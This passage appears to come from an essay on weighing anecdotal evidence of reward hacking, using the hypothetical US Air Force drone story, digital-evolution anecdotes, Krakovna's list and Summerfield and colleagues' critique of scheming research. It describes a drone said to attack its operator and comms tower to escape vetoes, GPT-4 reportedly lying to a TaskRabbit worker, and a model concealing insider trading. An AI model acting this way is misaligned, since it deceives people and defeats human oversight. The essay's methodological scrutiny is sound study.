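| A robot can behave this way | One well-documented case, or a calculation showing that the behaviour earns more reward | Little, if better cases exist |
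| This robot did behave this way | A first-hand account, footage or logs, and a test of other explanations | As much as the witness and the records are worth |
| Such behaviour is common | A count of all runs, including the uneventful ones | Almost nothing |
| The system meant to mislead someone | Evidence that it registered the truth and acted on what others could see or believe | Almost nothing |

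A single report can most easily establish that a behaviour is possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes small two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a light, some of which did so backwards. This was a valid solution, not gaming, but it shows that a learned controller on a physical robot can settle on driving in reverse. A writer who only wants to make that point can cite this paper instead of the Roomba tweet.

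Intent is the hardest claim to support with a single report. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that a deceiver must mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. Showing that OpenAI's simulated hand was deceptive would therefore require evidence that the policy registered whether it was holding the ball. The clip cannot provide that evidence, whichever explanation of the hovering is right.

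### Why plausibility does not confirm a report

People often defend a thinly sourced case by pointing out that it makes sense. The Roomba story does make sense under some rewards. But a well-known mechanism makes a story easier to invent as well as more likely to happen, and what matters is the balance between the two:

odds that a reported story is true = true stories that people report / false stories that people report

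The false ones include jokes, faulty memories and hypothetical examples that a listener took for fact.

A story about a robot is not necessarily more likely to be true because it describes a familiar kind of failure. Suppose people post 20 true stories and 10 false ones about robots that exploit a blind spot in their sensors, and 2 true stories and 1 false one about robots that fail in some way nobody has heard of. Two-thirds of the stories in each group are true. If there were 30 false blind-spot stories instead of 10, only 40% of the blind-spot stories would be true, and they would deserve less trust than the unfamiliar ones.

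Checking plausibility is still worthwhile because it can rule a story out. If ordinary Roombas had bumpers all the way round, the tweet's explanation would fail. Passing the check mostly means that the story could still be true.

Details are stronger evidence for a story when they would be harder to supply if the story were false. Footage and code are the obvious examples, but results that make the story less funny also help.

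### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, a story about a military drone passed most of these informal tests but turned out to be hypothetical. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarised his talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

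In Robinson and Bridgewater's account, "one simulated test" involved a drone that had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. They quote Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation" and "It killed the operator". The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

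Compared with the robot entries on the list, this looked like a fairly good report. The speaker had a relevant job, used the word "we", and described the reward, an attempted repair and a second exploit. Both exploits could also score higher than obeying the operator. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three. An obedient drone scores 70. A drone that removes the operator first scores 100, minus any penalty for doing so, which means it still comes out ahead if the penalty is less than 30 points. A drone that destroys the tower instead also scores 100, with no penalty.

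But the calculation assumes that the drone may fire unless someone tells it not to. If it needs approval before each strike, killing the operator prevents it from scoring. The drone could also learn to attack the operator or the tower only if the simulation included them as things it could hit, and a simulation for practising strikes on missile sites has no obvious need for either. IEEE Spectrum later said the details of the scenario made it fairly obvious in hindsight that the story was hypothetical. A reader could have raised these doubts immediately, but they would not have settled whether it was.

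Reports of the talk emerged on Thursday 1 June, according to the South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*. That day DroneXL (2023) attributed the story to "official statements", although it came from remarks at a conference. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* called it the US Air Force's "own Terminator movie moment". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a widely shared tweet that retold the story in five short sentences without mentioning a simulation, although the attached screenshot did mention one.

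The society added a correction on 2 June, nine days after the summit ended and one day after the press reports emerged. It said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to realise that this was "a plausible outcome".

The correction did not reach every version of the story. Willison (2023) had quoted the story on his blog late on Thursday night and later added an update to the post. But an Instagram video posted on the day of the correction still presented the story as fact. Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false on 5 June in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*. At least one saved copy of Robinson and Bridgewater's article still has the original wording without the notice.

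The official explanations also differ. An Air Force spokesperson told Air Force Times (2023) that Hamilton's comments were probably "taken out of context", whereas Hamilton accepted that he had misspoken. His explanation fits the published quotation better, because "We were training it in simulation" is hard to read as a hypothetical in any context. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run and found no details of where the thought experiment came from. The denial therefore rests partly on the word of an institution with a reputation to protect. Still, the only person known to have vouched for the story has withdrawn it, and nothing else supported it.

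Hamilton may be right that the outcome is plausible, which would be a good reason to design such a drone carefully but not a reason to believe that the event took place. People who find an outcome obvious have little motive to check whether it happened. One reader of Krakovna's list showed the same attitude, commenting that it seemed obvious things would go this way.

The drone does not appear in the April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*. This is only weak evidence that the list's checks work, because the copied version may predate the story.

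That the Roomba tweet has gone uncorrected for years is only slight evidence in its favour. Hamilton's story was corrected quickly, but journalists and fact-checkers could question the Air Force about it, and the society could ask him what he had meant. Nobody had a similar reason to question a pseudonymous hobbyist about a vacuum cleaner.

### What the number of entries leaves out

People post and submit entertaining failures, such as a robot throwing a pancake across a kitchen, far more often than dull ones, such as a robot standing still to save energy. The robot that stands still may be gaming its reward just as much. The length of a list of examples therefore depends on how entertaining the failures are as well as how often they occur.

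The table shows two invented years, each with 10,000 robot training runs.

| | Runs that game the reward | Share of those that someone submits | New entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming is rare but funny | 100 (1%) | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Gaming is common but dull | 3,000 (30%) | 1 in 300 | 10 |

The list grows by ten entries in both years, although gaming is 30 times as common in the second. Someone who has only the list cannot tell which year had more gaming.

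Selection also distorts the mix of cases. Suppose 90 of the 100 gaming runs in the first year end with a robot standing still, and 10 end with something spectacular. If people submit one of the dull cases and nine of the spectacular ones, 90% of the new entries will be spectacular, compared with 10% of the actual cases. A designer who used the list to decide what to watch for would look for spectacular behavior, when the usual result is a robot standing still.

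A single run is evidence of how often a behaviour occurs only if the result would have been published whatever it was, which is rarely true of anecdotes. If a team decides in advance to train one robot and publish whatever happens, and the robot games its reward, then a true rate below 5% would be surprising, because the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing the behaviour. This reasoning fails if people publish only when something odd happens. If 100 hobbyists each train one robot, and 1% of runs produce a certain trick, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see it and post a clip, while the runs without it go unreported.

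Gaming could still be as common as the list suggests, or more common. Lehman and colleagues explain why researchers leave such episodes out of their papers. Surprise is subjective, the episode is often irrelevant to the research question, and authors usually describe the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This is an informed impression from people in the field rather than a count, and they suggest surveying researchers as future work.

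### How Lehman and colleagues collected their cases

Researchers used stories passed around by word of mouth to argue that simulated evolution could be creative. Lehman and colleagues thought that arguments based on oral tradition "lack teeth", and they wanted to replace the stories.

The anecdotes in "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" came from a call sent to the field's mailing lists, which drew 90 submissions. The organizers chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and made everyone behind a selected submission a co-author. The paper describes the result as a fact-checked collection of first-hand accounts.

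This method is good at establishing who saw the behaviour, because a co-author puts a professional reputation behind the account, which the Roomba's pseudonymous owner did not. It does not correct for selection, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their collection a "greatest hits". They also rely on the experimenters' own reports of what surprised them. Their source for one detail, that robots which had found food hid their light from competitors by driving behind the food, is a personal communication.

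The best accounts in the collection include a test of the explanation. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous, and some did well while ignoring most of what they sensed. The researchers noticed that safe and poisonous items always alternated, so an animal could succeed by eating every second item. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem, which gives readers good reason to accept the explanation.

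In another example, Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a logic problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work, and the experimenters suspected an exploit. They tested it on every possible case, expecting to find an error in the scoring, and it passed them all. The solution used the order in which the software evaluated its rules as part of its logic. Without this test, the experimenters might have wrongly reported a hack.

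### The dispute over anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute offer the most relevant criticism, although they write about language models, not robots. They examine research into "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not share. They argue that much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, the theory is weak, and researchers interpret their findings too strongly.

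Summerfield and colleagues compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but the researchers had not worked out how often two signs would fit a situation by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim also produced a 16-sign string that mostly repeated requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues liken this habit of signing until the treat arrives to reward hacking.

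Their main modern example is a widely repeated story that the language model GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lied that it was blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so readers cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. Retellings of the robot stories have dropped details in much the same way.

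In a study of language models playing chess, the researchers defined hacking to include unexpected moves because such moves might be meant to confuse the opponent. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model may simply have played badly. The same objection applies to a robot's odd movement until someone compares it with a control run in which the suspected loophole is closed.

Defenders of anecdotes reasonably reply that proving something exists doesn't require knowing how often it happens. Summerfield and colleagues, who are critics of anecdotal evidence, quote a study of a model that concealed insider trading. The study presents its single example as an "existence proof" and draws no conclusion about how likely the behaviour is in practice. The critics accept that anecdotes can illustrate risks and worst cases, and they cite Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 post when explaining why scheming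 is possible in theory. The two sides therefore agree on more than the tone of the argument suggests.

Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern would show which. Researchers can look for a pattern in a robot's behaviour in two ways. They can run the trained policy again to see whether the behaviour was an accident of one attempt, which may take minutes if someone has saved the policy. They can also train a new policy from scratch to see whether the set-up tends to produce the behaviour, which takes longer but gives better evidence about the reward.

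Krakovna makes modest claims for the list. She has used it in outreach and research, and she thinks it is popular partly because it is fun to read. She writes that people who hear a single example often reply that the designer could just close the loophole. That reply is harder to maintain after 50 examples, since each loophole looks obvious only in hindsight.

The argument does not depend on any one entry. If 10 of the 50 were false, the other 40 would still show that designers overlook many different things. But the list doesn't show how often they do so, or that closing loopholes one at a time fails. OpenAI and Ha both reported successful repairs, which the list omits, so the loopholes look harder to fix than they do in the original sources.

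Krakovna also used the examples to distinguish a badly designed reward from a sound one that the system tampers with because of an implementation fault. A made-up example could illustrate that distinction equally well. Accuracy matters more when readers repeat the stories as fact. One reader wrote that before the list appeared, they had to think of an example on the spot and could not be sure that it had ever happened, but afterwards they had a stock of examples they "knew had actually happened". Krakovna's checks do not justify that much confidence in an entry like the Roomba.

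The list *Specification Gaming Examples* can record doubt about its entries. In one entry, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* made a key reappear by exploiting what looked like a flaw in the software running the game. Someone later added a note that this may be an intentional feature, with a link to the discussion, and the entry stayed on the list. The Roomba entry could include a similar short note that its only known source is a tweet.
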